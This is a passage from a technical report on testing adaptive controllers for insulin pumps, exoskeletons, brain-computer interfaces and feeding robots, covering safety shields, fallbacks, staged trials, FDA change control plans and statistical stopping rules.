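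An average error does not give *α* directly, because it also counts forecasts that were too low, which are harmless here. As a rough guide, suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. With an average error of 30 mg/dL, the forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 40% of the time, and with an average error of 8 mg/dL, about 16% of the time. These figures are for a single moment, but the premise requires the error to stay within the margin for two hours.

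The forecasting model also learned from glucose records generated by a single CPO-trained controller running without a shield. Its forecasts may be less accurate with other controllers, or with the shield active, because patients then go through different sequences of doses and meals.

A developer can test whether the forecast error stays within the margin for a new patient by recording forecasts and comparing them with what happened. To show with 95% confidence that the error exceeds the margin in at most 5% of periods, it would have to stay within the margin in all of the first 59. That takes about five days at 12 separate periods a day. The calculation assumes that the periods are independent and that later days are similar. The test covers only the doses the patient received, but the shield compares several doses before each decision, and nobody can observe what the rejected ones would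 have done.

The margin can also adapt to the forecast errors. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that estimates hidden properties such as friction during use and sets its bounds by conformal prediction. Basic conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors. With 99 past forecasts and *α* = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest overestimate. If that is 28 mg/dL, the threshold for the insulin shield rises from 80 to 98 mg/dL.

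On simulated benchmark tasks with unfamiliar dynamics, the adaptive shield balanced reward and safety better than the methods it was compared with. For a diabetic patient, a threshold of 98 would block many harmless doses and raise average glucose. Basic conformal prediction also assumes that new prediction errors resemble past ones, so the error during a first session of hard exercise could still exceed the margin.

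### Penalties instead of blocking

The theorem assumes that the shield never allows an action whose forecast crosses the threshold, but the implemented shield only makes such actions less likely. It subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability and rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose the controller gives a dangerous dose a probability of 99% and no dose a probability of 1%. A penalty of 5 multiplies the weight of the dangerous dose by e⁻⁵, reducing it to about 0.0067, compared with 0.01 for no dose. A device that chooses at random in proportion to these weights still gives the dangerous dose 40% of the time. With a penalty of 15, it does so about three times in 100,000. The size of the penalty therefore matters most when the controller is confidently wrong, which is likely with an unfamiliar patient.

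If the shield flags every option it has checked and penalizes them all equally, the controller's preferences among them stay the same. The shield does not forecast the outcomes of bolus sizes that the controller rated as unlikely, so these get no forecast-based penalty and become more likely than before. A hard block would avoid this only if the device had a safe action to use when every checked option fails.

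The larger departure from the theorem is that the forecast check is off while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. In this range, small amounts of noise made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrate. The researchers therefore left these decisions to the controller and fixed rules, such as the simulator's block on boluses when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. This prevents repeated interventions, but it also removes the forecast check when glucose is low or close to it.

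These differences may explain some of the remaining low glucose. Shielded controllers from the seven methods that trained successfully still had low-glucose event rates of 4% to 10% in type 1 patients and up to 14% in type 2 patients without pumps.

### Switching off an exoskeleton

When the ankle exoskeleton of Tourk and colleagues switches off, a healthy person can keep walking, but a wearer who is relying on its torque, for example to climb a step on a weak leg, may fall.

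The timing of the handover is a separate risk. The belt went slack after an average delay of 0.45 seconds, about 40% of a 1.1-second stride. The control program cut the torque command within 6 milliseconds of a flag, so shortening the delay would mainly require faster detection.

The detector was also least reliable near changes between familiar and unfamiliar movement, when it mattered most for the handover. It classified 65.5% of windows correctly within half a second of a change, compared with 89.1% at other times. Part of this gap comes from the labels, because the three human observers also disagreed most often near these changes.

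Tourk and colleagues recommend scaling the torque up and down gradually. A gradual release gives the wearer time to adjust but keeps badly timed torque on the ankle for longer. The best duration may be shorter for a healthy wearer, whose main danger is badly timed torque, than for a stroke survivor, whose main danger is losing support.

To test the handover, a developer can trigger the switch-off at different points in the stride while participants wearing harnesses walk on level ground, use stairs and stand up. The test should measure how long torque continues after the trigger, how much of it acts while the foot is in the air, and whether the wearer stumbles. It should include false alarms during ordinary walking, since those will be the most common switch-offs for many users. Once tests with healthy people have shown that the mechanism works, the developer also needs to test it with people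 who depend on the device.

### Suspending insulin

Insulin continues to lower glucose after the pump that delivered it stops. Suppose 3 units are still active in the body and the background rate is 1 unit an hour. A 30-minute suspension withholds only half a unit, while the 3 units keep working. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian diabetes associations, therefore warns that suspension acts too slowly to treat low glucose. Suspension has to begin before glucose is low, based on a forecast. The commercial system Basal-IQ suspends insulin if it predicts a level of 80 mg/dL or less within 30 minutes, or if the current reading is 70 mg/dL or less.

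Suspending insulin early can work well. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* describes 52 automatic suspensions in ten people who took no extra carbohydrate. None was associated with low glucose, and they lasted 41 minutes on average. In the 35 suspensions that lasted at least 20 minutes and had a clear turning point, glucose rose by an average of 23 mg/dL, but the rise varied widely (standard deviation 25 mg/dL). Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many of the 52 episodes would have ended in low glucose if the pump had kept running.

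An insulin suspension causes harm when it lasts too long or when the user also eats. The Italian statement calls the second case "double treatment", because the carbohydrate and the missing insulin both raise glucose. A long interruption can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in a body without enough insulin. According to the review *Severe Hypoglycemia*, if the user ignores the alarms, pumps that suspend at low glucose stop delivery for up to two hours and then resume the programmed rate. It reports that ketoacidosis is infrequent with these systems.

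A two-hour limit on insulin suspension protects a user whose sensor wrongly reads low, but it may restart insulin for someone whose glucose really is low. A developer should test both cases, along with a user who eats during the suspension and one who sleeps through the alarm. The FDA describes a suitable method, hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real pump runs in real time while a computer simulates the patient. The developer also has to measure any delay the test equipment adds. The test should record glucose for several hours after insulin resumes, because a test that ends when the low is over will miss the rebound.

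### Stopping a feeding robot

The FDA's guidance does not cover feeding robots, which do not regulate a bodily quantity. The harm from stopping a feeding robot depends on where its arm is. The arm can usually hold still safely halfway between the plate and the user. If the fork is in the user's mouth, a rigid arm could injure someone who coughs or has a spasm. Cutting power could let the arm drop, and pulling back could drag the fork against the teeth.

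A feeding robot needs more than one way to stop. It could hold still when it is far from the face, yield to gentle pressure when the fork is in the mouth, and withdraw only after the user has let go of the fork. A user who can move only a little also needs a way to request a stop that works with food in the mouth, such as a switch or a sound.

A developer can first test these stops on a dummy head with force sensors, triggering a fault at every stage of a bite. An arm moving at 0.2 metres per second with a 0.3-second delay travels 6 centimetres before it begins to brake. The test should include sudden head movements and measure both the stopping distance and the peak force on the mouth.

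### Repeated switching and returning control

Any fallback can switch on and off repeatedly when a reading stays near the threshold that triggers it. Suppose a pump suspends insulin when its glucose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL and resumes when the forecast rises above 80. Noise that moves the forecast between 79 and 81 could switch the pump at every five-minute reading, or 12 times an hour. In an exoskeleton, the same problem would turn assistance on and off within a few steps.

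The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for stopping and restarting. If the pump resumes only above 90 mg/dL, noise of a few mg/dL cannot restart it. Requiring a minimum time in each state has a similar effect. Both remedies keep the device in its fallback for longer, so the developer has to check that the extra time without insulin or assistance is safe. The test should hold readings close to the threshold for long periods, count the switches, and measure their combined effect on the user.

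The return to automatic control needs its own test, because the user's condition may have changed in the meantime. Suppose a pump loses its sensor signal and the user injects 3 units of insulin by hand. When the signal returns, glucose may still be high because the injection has not yet taken effect. A controller with no record of the injection could give the same 3 units again. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given during the interruption before automatic control resumes. The developer should test what happens when the user enters the wrong amount or ignores the prompt.

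## Testing controllers that adapt to their user

A fallback only limits the harm from a controller that does not suit its user, whereas adaptation is meant to make the controller suit the user better. Adaptation also complicates testing, because a held-out test of the released controller covers only the version before it adapts.

### A good final score after an unsafe start

Developers often report how well a controller works once it has adapted. Suppose an ankle exoskeleton mistimes 30% of its pushes when a new wearer sets off. Adaptation then lowers the rate, which after *n* strides is

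*r*(*n*) = 1% + 29% × e^(−*n*/100)

A fixed controller mistimes 3% of pushes throughout.

| Strides taken | Current error rate, adapting controller | Total mistimed pushes, adapting controller | Total mistimed pushes, fixed controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 11.7% | 19 | 3 |
| 200 | 4.9% | 27 | 6 |
| 500 | 1.2% | 34 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 39 | 30 |

After 500 strides, the adapting controller's error rate is less than half the fixed controller's, so a test that recorded only the final score would rank it higher. But it gave the wearer 19 mistimed pushes in the first 100 strides, less than two minutes of walking. Its total number of mistimed pushes does not fall below the fixed controller's until about 1,450 strides.

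The developer could let the fixed controller drive the motors while the learning controller trains in the background, then switch over when the learning controller's error rate drops below 3%, after about 270 strides. That error rate may be misleadingly low, though, because the learning controller is not yet part of the closed loop, so the switch should happen at low torque.

A test protocol for an adapting controller has to cover starting performance, the amount of data needed, harm during learning, final performance and retention of earlier abilities. For an exoskeleton, it could run as follows:

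1. Before any adaptation, measure performance on a new user who is wearing a harness, with the torque reduced. Test a fixed controller in the same way.
2. Let the controller adapt, and save a copy after set amounts of data, such as 1, 5 and 20 minutes.
3. Count harmful events during the whole process, and stop if they exceed a limit agreed in advance.
4. Switch learning off and test each saved copy on movements that it did not adapt to. The results show how much data the controller needs and how good it finally gets.
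5. Take the last copy back to the speeds, slopes and activities that the original controller handled, and check that it still handles them.

The protocol should also include bad data. A controller might adapt to a slipped sensor, or to a day of limping on a sore foot, and then assist badly when the problem is gone. The developer needs to know how long the controller takes to recover and whether the user can restore an earlier version.

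Harm during learning isn't always physical. In rehabilitation with a brain-computer interface, the feedback is part of the treatment. *An Inter- and Intra-Subject Transfer Calibration Scheme for Improving Feedback Performance*, which reports on patients, describes feedback from inaccurate trials as bad for them.

### Aligning old and new data without labels

Labelling data is often the part of adaptation that takes the most work. To label exoskeleton readings with true joint torques, researchers need motion capture and force plates, and the labelled data may become useless when a sensor moves. Domain adaptation reduces the need for new labels by combining labelled data from an old setting with unlabelled data from the new one.

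Scherpereel used it to prepare a controller for a hip and knee exoskeleton:

1. He took recordings of people moving without an exoskeleton, for which the joint torques were known, and calculated what sensors on the device would have read.
2. He added real sensor readings from ten people who wore the exoskeleton with its motors off. These had no torque labels.
3. A translator network learned to convert the calculated readings into realistic ones. A second network tried to tell the converted readings from real ones, and training adjusted the translator to make this harder. Another translator converted readings in the opposite direction, and a round trip had to reproduce the original, which discouraged the translators from discarding information.
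4. The converted readings kept their known torques, and a torque estimator learned from these pairs.

Eight new people then used the exoskeleton with its motors on for eight activities, including stairs, sudden changes of direction and throwing a heavy ball. *GaTech 2025 (Domain Adaptation)*, which describes the resulting dataset, lists the participants as able-bodied adults. The torque errors were larger than those of a network trained on all the available labelled exoskeleton data, by the amounts shown in the table.

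| Labelled exoskeleton data used | Hip, no translation | Hip, with translation | Knee, no translation | Knee, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 26% | 55% | 33% |
| Four people doing four activities (5% of the labels) | 38% | 11% | 48% | 20% |

The controller with neither translation nor labels was too unstable at the hip for a person to start using it safely, so its figures come from recordings. On earlier recordings, its hip error had been 50% above that of the fully trained network. The untranslated controller with a few labels had been 36% above, and it ran on all eight people. A developer could not have worked out from error scores on recordings where between those two figures the device becomes unstable, if stability depends on the error score at all.

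Scherpereel and colleagues published the work in *Science Robotics* in 2025. A summary from their laboratory, *Keaton and Carlos Published a New Paper in Science Roboitcs* (EPIC Lab), describes the method as working without device-specific datasets. The method can do without *labelled* data from the device, but its second step needs recordings from the real exoskeleton. The summary also reports reductions in energy use of 9.5% to 14.6% without stating the baseline. The baseline matters because the earlier controller for this exoskeleton saved energy in level walking only when compared with wearing the device switched off.

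The controller adapted to a new device before anyone used it and then stayed fixed, so the experiment shows that it worked for new people but does not show that it improved as they wore the device.

In *Toward Pose Invariant Bionic Limb Control*, Hannius, Laezza and Zbinden (2025) adapted a decoder to each user. Eleven non-disabled people controlled a virtual hand through eight pairs of electrodes on the forearm. The decoder had to recognise six finger movements and rest, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Turning the palm upwards changes the muscle signals, so a decoder trained only on palm-down signals may misread them.

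The method uses an encoder, which summarises the signals, and two classifiers that learn from labelled palm-down data. Training then maximises the classifiers' disagreement on unlabelled palm-up data, which exposes the signals that the labelled data do not cover. Next, it adjusts the encoder until the classifiers agree on those signals again, and the cycle repeats.

The table gives the average accuracy in live use for ten of the participants. The researchers excluded the eleventh because an electrode had come loose.

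| Training data | Palm down | Palm up |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled palm-down | 55% | 49% |
| Labelled palm-down and unlabelled palm-up | 62% | 58% |
| Labelled palm-down and labelled palm-up | 60% | 62% |

The palm-down column tests retention, and adaptation did not lower accuracy in the original pose. In the new pose, accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 19%. The evidence for this gain is weak, because its p-value of 0.048 would not remain significant after correction for the paper's seven comparisons between live results. Even the best decoder was wrong more than a third of the time. Such errors are harmless with a virtual hand, but a physical hand holding a hot drink could spill it.

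Using unlabelled data also saved no recording time in this experiment, because participants followed the same prompts for about ten minutes in each of the two poses. The researchers then withheld the palm-up labels from the adapting decoder. Hannius and colleagues expect savings to come from signals that a prosthesis stores during daily life.

Such signals would be harder to align. Both studies used old and new data that contained the same activities, and Hannius and colleagues recorded each movement equally often. Suppose instead that half of the labelled signals are grips and half are rest, while only 5% of the signals from a day at home are grips. A method that matched the two distributions exactly would make half of the home signals look like grips, so at least 45% of the home signals would be rest signals that the hand classifies as grips. A developer should therefore test alignment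 on unlabelled data with a realistic mix of activities.

### Fast adaptation from a demonstration

Meta-learning trains a network to adapt with only a small amount of new data. *Motion Adaptation Across Users and Tasks for Exoskeletons via Meta-Learning* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an elbow exoskeleton, using arm movements from videos and motion-capture recordings of 42 tasks.

For each task *m*, training splits the data into two parts. It first adjusts the network's weights *θ* with one step on the first part:

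*θ*′ₘ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*ₘ(*θ*)

Here *L*ₘ is the prediction error on that part and *α* is the step size. Training then measures the error of the adjusted weights *θ*′ₘ on the second part of the data and changes the original *θ* to reduce that error summed over all tasks. The resulting starting weights may not predict any single task well, but they can quickly improve on any of them.

A network with one weight, *θ*, shows why a few steps can be enough. If the error is (*θ* − *c*)², where *c* is the user's ideal weight, and the step size *α* is 0.25, each step halves the distance between *θ* and *c*. After five steps, about 3% of the original distance remains. Real networks have far more complicated errors, and meta-learning searches for starting weights from which a few steps work nearly as well.

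A person first performs the task wearing the exoskeleton with its motor off. The network trains on that recording for five steps, then predicts the elbow's next angle from its recent movement. The motor pulls the arm towards the predicted angle and adds torque to offset the weight of any object the person is carrying.

Five people with no experience of the exoskeleton, aged 26 on average, tried it in three tasks: making an OK sign, carrying bottled water and lifting a dumbbell. The paper mentions no patients. Muscle activity was on average 37% to 54% lower with the exoskeleton than without it, depending on the task.

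This result does not show that adaptation helped, because Ma and colleagues did not test the exoskeleton with the unadapted network. In the two carrying and lifting tasks, some of the benefit probably came from the torque that offset the load, which a fixed controller could also supply. The paper's other main measure, a tracking error of at most 0.042 radians (2.4°), describes how closely the motor followed the predicted path, and a motor can follow a wrong prediction just as closely.

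The paper also proves that the exoskeleton settles at its target angle, but the proof assumes that the target is constant, the load estimate is exact and the user's arm exerts no force.

Patients' main obstacle is having to provide a demonstration. Someone who cannot lift an arm cannot demonstrate the movement, and someone who lifts it only partway after a stroke would train the network to stop there. A therapist could move the arm, but the recording would lack the patient's own timing. A test with patients should compare their own demonstrations with therapist-guided ones and measure the first assisted movement separately, because a poor demonstration would first cause harm then.

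### Recalibration during use

The third method keeps changing the controller while the person uses it. For example, in *Transfer learning promotes acquisition of individual BCI skills*, Kumar, Alawieh and colleagues gave a decoder trained on one experienced user's brain signals to 18 healthy people who had never used a brain-computer interface. Over five sessions, the new users practised controlling a bar on a screen and a car in a racing game.

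One form of recalibration, called recentring, needs no labels. In a simplified version with a single signal:

1. The expert's signal averages 10, and the decoder interprets values below 10 as "left" and values above 10 as "right".
2. A new user's signal averages 14, so the decoder would answer "right" nearly every time.
3. The program keeps a running average of the new user's signal and subtracts the difference of 4 from each reading before decoding it.

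The second form also recalibrated the decoder itself, using labelled data from each person. Kumar and colleagues found that recentring alone did about as well for these users.

Recentring assumes that the new user's average differs from the expert's for reasons unrelated to what the user wants. If someone steers right for several minutes, the running average rises, and the program starts subtracting part of the intended signal. A test should therefore include long periods in which the user gives only one command. It should also last for weeks, because errors can build up over many days, as they did in the simulated recalibration described earlier.

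The four studies had 42 participants in total, and none reports testing a patient. They support the claim that these methods can work in people with typical movement and brain signals, but they did not test whether the methods work after a stroke or an amputation.

### When the user is learning too

Users improve with practice, so a better score after five sessions does not show that recalibration worked. People have to learn to produce the brain activity that controls a device, which often takes considerable time and effort, according to the review *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography*. Kumar and colleagues saw signs of this learning when the signal features that controlled the device, which were the expert's at first, became specific to each user.

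Suppose users reach 60% of targets with the original decoder in the first session and 85% with an updated one in the fifth. To separate the effect of practice from that of the updates, the researchers can bring back the original decoder for part of the fifth session, alternating the two decoders in random order without telling the users. If users now reach 72% of targets with the original decoder, practice accounts for 12 points of the 25-point gain and the updates for 13.

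That comparison may overstate the benefit of the updates, because the users have spent recent sessions with the newer decoder and are out of practice with the old one. A stronger design randomly assigns some people to a decoder that never changes. If that group reaches 78% by the fifth session, updating added 7 points rather than 13.

*A continuous pursuit dataset for online deep learning-based EEG brain-computer interface* comes close to the first design. In one part of the study, healthy people used a traditional decoder and a neural network over up to eight sessions, and the network was retrained after each session. The two decoders also differ in design, so a difference in their results could come from either the decoder design or the retraining. A frozen copy of the same neural network would have been a cleaner comparison.

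Hannius and colleagues tested their controllers in random order, as did Scherpereel, so that practice did not consistently favour one of them. Random ordering works for a controller that is already adapted when the test begins, but it cannot show what happens when user and controller keep responding to each other for months.

The user's learning can also conflict with the controller's. Suppose a decoder sends a cursor 10° too far to the right, and the user learns to aim 10° to the left. An update that corrects the decoder will then send the cursor 10° too far to the left until the user unlearns the habit. On recorded data with known targets, the update looks like a pure improvement, so the developer also has to test it with people who are used to the old version.

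### Approval for planned updates

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the FDA for a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the FDA has reviewed in advance. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists its three parts, which for an ankle exoskeleton might contain the following:

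- **The planned modifications:** retraining the gait-phase network on recordings from more stroke survivors, with the same sensors and torque limits.
- **The method for developing, validating and implementing them:** a test on people left out of training, limits on mistimed pushes for each wearer, and a gradual release with a way to go back.
- **An assessment of their impact:** for example, the risk that more data from slow walkers makes the timing worse for fast ones.

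A change outside the plan, such as offering the exoskeleton to children, would still need its own submission.

The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and again in August 2025. The 2025 version includes a flowchart and example scenarios for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The 2024 version had added a section on version control (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*). Version control is harder for a controller that adapts to each user, because two devices with the same software version can behave differently. To investigate a fall, the manufacturer would need the exact weights the controller was using when the fall happened.

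A separate draft from August 2024 covers plans for all medical devices, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final version as a priority. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes an analysis of devices from 2023 to 2025 in which most manufacturers had no such plan.

### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

A plan that checks each update only against the previous version can let performance fall gradually. Suppose the exoskeleton's manufacturer accepts an update if it improves timing on either level ground or slopes and makes neither worse by more than 5 percentage points. Each update gains 1.25 points on one surface and loses 2.5 on the other, and the surface that improves alternates from one update to the next. Every update passes, but after every two updates, timing is 1.25 points worse on both surfaces.

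| Version | Correct timing, level ground | Correct timing, slopes | Acceptable compared with the previous version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | |
| Update 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% | Yes |
| Update 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% | Yes |
| Update 3 | 86.25% | 90% | Yes |
| Update 4 | 87.5% | 87.5% | Yes |
| Update 8 | 85% | 85% | Yes |

Every update passes, but the eighth version is 5 points worse than the original on both surfaces. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this bio-creep in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The term comes from drug trials in which each new drug can pass even if it is slightly worse than the last.

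They simulated the same pattern of gains and losses in a diagnostic program's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people, respectively, that it classifies correctly). Under a rule that compared each candidate with the latest approved version, both fell from about 79% to about 72% after an average of nine updates. The researchers designed this sequence to provoke bio-creep, so the simulation shows that the decline is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

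Always comparing candidates with the original version can still let harmful updates through. In a second simulation, the candidates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. They soon beat the original so easily that about 42 updates passed, many of them worse than the version they replaced.

Feng and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. First, a candidate must be acceptable compared with *every* version approved so far. In the exoskeleton example, this rule blocks update 2, which is worse than the original on both surfaces. In the first simulation, the rule kept both measures at about 78%.

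Second, the manufacturer has an error budget that limits the expected number of wrong approvals in any period of a set length, because repeated testing gives unacceptable updates more chances to pass by luck. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 wrong approvals over 15 rounds of testing. Testing each candidate uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once that test falls outside the period. In one variant, the budget also grows when a new version proves better than the current benchmark.

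Stricter tests delay good updates. When every candidate update was a large improvement, performance ended at about 80% under both the strict and lenient rules, but average performance along the way was one to two points lower under the strict rules.

The guarantee depends on conditions staying the same. In another simulation, where the ranking of candidate and approved versions changed over time, updating under the first strict rule averaged 69%, compared with 71% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops approval rules for data that shift over time. For long-running programs, Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

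Their method also applies to software that informs a decision, where the manufacturer can run old and new versions on the same patient records and compare the outputs. For a closed-loop device such as an exoskeleton or insulin pump, recordings made with the current version do not show what a candidate version would have done, so the manufacturer has to compare the versions with the motors on or insulin flowing. To compare a candidate with every earlier version, the manufacturer needs more sessions with each user and has to keep the earlier versions working.

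## Staged trials and regulatory approval

Earlier tests cannot remove all of the risk to the first person who wears a device while a new controller runs its motors. A staged trial limits that risk by increasing exposure in steps, each of which depends on the results of the one before. Before each stage, the developer should write down the criteria for continuing and for stopping, because it is tempting to relax a limit that a device has narrowly missed.

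### Six stages for an ankle exoskeleton

The table shows how a trial of an ankle exoskeleton for stroke survivors could run. The limits are examples.

| Stage | New conditions | Evidence needed to continue | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test on a rig | Real motors, sensors and delays; deliberate faults, such as a lost sensor signal | Torque within 10% of the command; release of the ankle after every fault | Any torque above the hardware limit |
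| Silent operation | Stroke survivors' gaits, canes and loose straps, with the motors off | Correct timing on 95% of strides for each wearer | Pain or stumbling caused by the boots |
| Supervised use by healthy volunteers | Motors on, so the controller affects its own readings | No push above 1 Nm during swing; no stumble after a switch-off | A fall into the harness caused by the device |
| Supervised use by stroke survivors | Weak ankles, fatigue, reliance on the torque | The same limits for each wearer; balance no worse than without the device | A fall into the harness, or stumbles above an agreed rate |
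| Home use | Stairs, rugs, poor fitting, weeks of wear, no researcher nearby | Falls no more frequent than before the trial; users can stop the device unaided | A serious injury, or a fault the user cannot clear safely |
| Monitored release | Thousands of users, worn parts, software updates | Injury rate below a preset limit | Injury rate above the limit, or several similar failures |

In silent operation, the controller calculates its commands but the device does not carry them out. Patients can therefore supply data before anyone has tested the motors on a person, and the developer can find out early if the controller makes errors on their gaits. But good results in silent operation are not enough, because a controller can still drift once it drives the device, as the ankle output of Shim and colleagues' prosthesis did.

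Healthy volunteers come before patients in the powered stages because they can usually recover from a badly timed push. If the developer changes the controller, the device should repeat every earlier stage whose result the change could affect. An ethics board must approve the stages that involve people, and in the United States the FDA must also approve a trial of a device that poses a significant risk.

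### Stopping rules and repeated looks at the data

Suppose the developer has to show that the exoskeleton times its pushes correctly for at least 90% of stroke survivors. As calculated earlier, 29 successes out of 29 would be enough at the 5% significance level.

If one of the 29 wearers has a bad result, the developer might recruit 17 more and accept one failure in 46. After a second failure, the developer might continue to 61 wearers and accept two. Each criterion would be valid in a trial with a single planned analysis, but using all three gives the device three chances to pass. A device that works for exactly 90% of wearers has a 4.7% chance of passing at the first analysis, 2.5% at the second and 1.8% at the third. The total is 9.0%, nearly twice the intended error rate.

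The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of looks, so with three looks each criterion has an error rate of at most 1.67%. The trial then needs more people.

| Failures accepted | Wearers needed with one planned look | Wearers needed with three looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 39 |
| 1 | 46 | 58 |
| 2 | 61 | 75 |

This correction is slightly stricter than necessary because the three looks use overlapping data. Other schemes allow very little error at the early looks, so only an overwhelming result can end the trial early.

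A rule for stopping because of harm has to work after every session. One option is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The developer chooses an acceptable rate *p*₀ and an unacceptable rate *p*₁, such as stumbles in 2% and 10% of sessions, and keeps a running score:

score = *a* × ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + *b* × ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

Here *a* is the number of sessions with a stumble and *b* is the number without. Each session with a stumble adds 1.61 to the score, and each session without one subtracts 0.085. For an error rate of about 5% in each direction, the trial stops for harm when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and the device passes when the score falls to −2.94.

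Stumbles in two of the first five sessions would therefore stop the trial. The device would pass after 35 sessions without a stumble, or after 55 if one session included a stumble. These limits already account for checking the score after every session, so they need no further correction.

Repeated sessions with the same person are not independent, although the calculation assumes they are, so each wearer also needs a separate limit. A serious injury should stop the trial regardless of the score.

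### Why healthy volunteers' results cannot be added to patients' results

Suppose 50 healthy volunteers and 10 stroke survivors use the exoskeleton without a fall. For all 60 people, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 5% on the share of users who would fall, but the limit is 26% for the stroke survivors alone.

The 5% limit applies to a population in which five out of six users are healthy. If no healthy user ever fell and 26% of stroke survivors did, the rate in that population would be 26%/6 = 4.3%, which is within the limit. The exoskeleton's intended users are all stroke survivors, so only the 26% limit applies to them. Recruiting another 500 healthy volunteers would lower the combined limit to about 0.5% but wouldn't show how often stroke survivors fall.

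The volunteers' results are still useful for finding faults that do not depend on the wearer, such as a software crash or an overheating motor. These results can justify moving to the next stage, but they do not reduce the number of patients needed in that stage.

Trial evidence can be uneven, as it was for an early feeding robot. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports roughly 2,000 feeding attempts with nine able-bodied people, who could turn away from the fork. The robot later fed a man with a motor impairment in his home for three days. The paper reports 70 feedings there without an anomaly, but that count leaves out any feedings that went wrong, so it doesn't give a failure rate for the home.

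### Carrying confidence into wider use

Once a device has worked safely for its intended users, the developer has to decide how much further use that record supports. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a method for self-driving vehicles that they say applies to the early deployment of any system.

The method starts with *P*, the probability, judged before any use, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If the system does have such a fault, its failure rate is unknown, so the method assumes whichever rate makes the prediction worst. Let *x* be the probability that a faulty system would have got through its past use without a mishap, and let *k* be the amount of future use divided by the amount of past use. The probability of no mishap in the future is then at least the smallest value,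 over all *x* from 0 to 1, of

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1+*k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

The worst case is an intermediate failure rate, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed already and one with a very low rate will probably not fail soon. With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the worst case occurs when *x* is about 0.7, and the result is 0.94. If stroke survivors have used an exoskeleton for 200 hours without a mishap, a developer who started with 90% confidence can therefore be 94% confident that the next 1,000 hours will also pass without one.

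Most of that confidence existed before the trial. To be 95% confident that a device will run without failure for as much future use as past use, *P* must be 82%. *P* must be 92% for five times as much use and about 95% for 100 times as much, so a short clean trial adds almost nothing to a prediction about long-term use.

The more devices are in use, the sooner they use up the supported hours. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, and those 120 vehicle-months support 600 more at 95% confidence. Five vehicles would take ten years to accumulate 600 vehicle-months, but a fleet that adds ten vehicles every month would take about ten months. Starting with three new vehicles a month for the first year keeps the period covered above 15 months. An exoskeleton manufacturer could slow the early stages of a release in the same way.

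The calculation is valid only if future use resembles past use. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using summer operation to predict safety in winter. The method can therefore support giving the same exoskeleton to more stroke survivors in similar homes, but not moving from healthy volunteers to patients or from a clinic to homes. After such a move, the count of clean hours must restart at zero.

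An exception applies when a change makes conditions no more dangerous, because the old record then gives a conservative estimate of the risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods that use this kind of assumption to reuse evidence after a vehicle changes. Similarly, an exoskeleton's record in difficult homes might support its use in a supervised clinic, but trials usually go the other way, from easier conditions to harder ones.

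A high value of *P* is also hard to justify for a learned controller. Bishop and colleagues consider freedom from faults plausible for a simple safety monitor but generally not for complex functions that rely on machine learning. They suggest instead using the probability that the failure rate is below some small limit. The predicted rate then cannot fall below that limit, however long the system runs without a mishap. If the limit is one mishap in 1,000 uses, even a million uses without a mishap would not lower the predicted rate below one in 1,000.

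In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave an example of how much a small doubt about a safety analysis matters. Suppose the analysis puts the probability of a mishap at one in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall probability is then 90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻², or about one in 1,000. Nearly all of that probability comes from the doubt about the analysis, which operation without mishaps can gradually reduce.

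Under this method, a single mishap removes all confidence because it proves that the system has a fault. An exoskeleton developer would therefore have to count only rare events, such as a fall with an injury, as mishaps and monitor stumbles with a separate rule.

### A feeding robot's move from campus to home

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon et al., 2025) describes a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. The user taps a piece of food on a phone or tablet screen, and an image model outlines it. The arm picks the food up with a fork, finds the user's face with a camera and moves the fork to their mouth.

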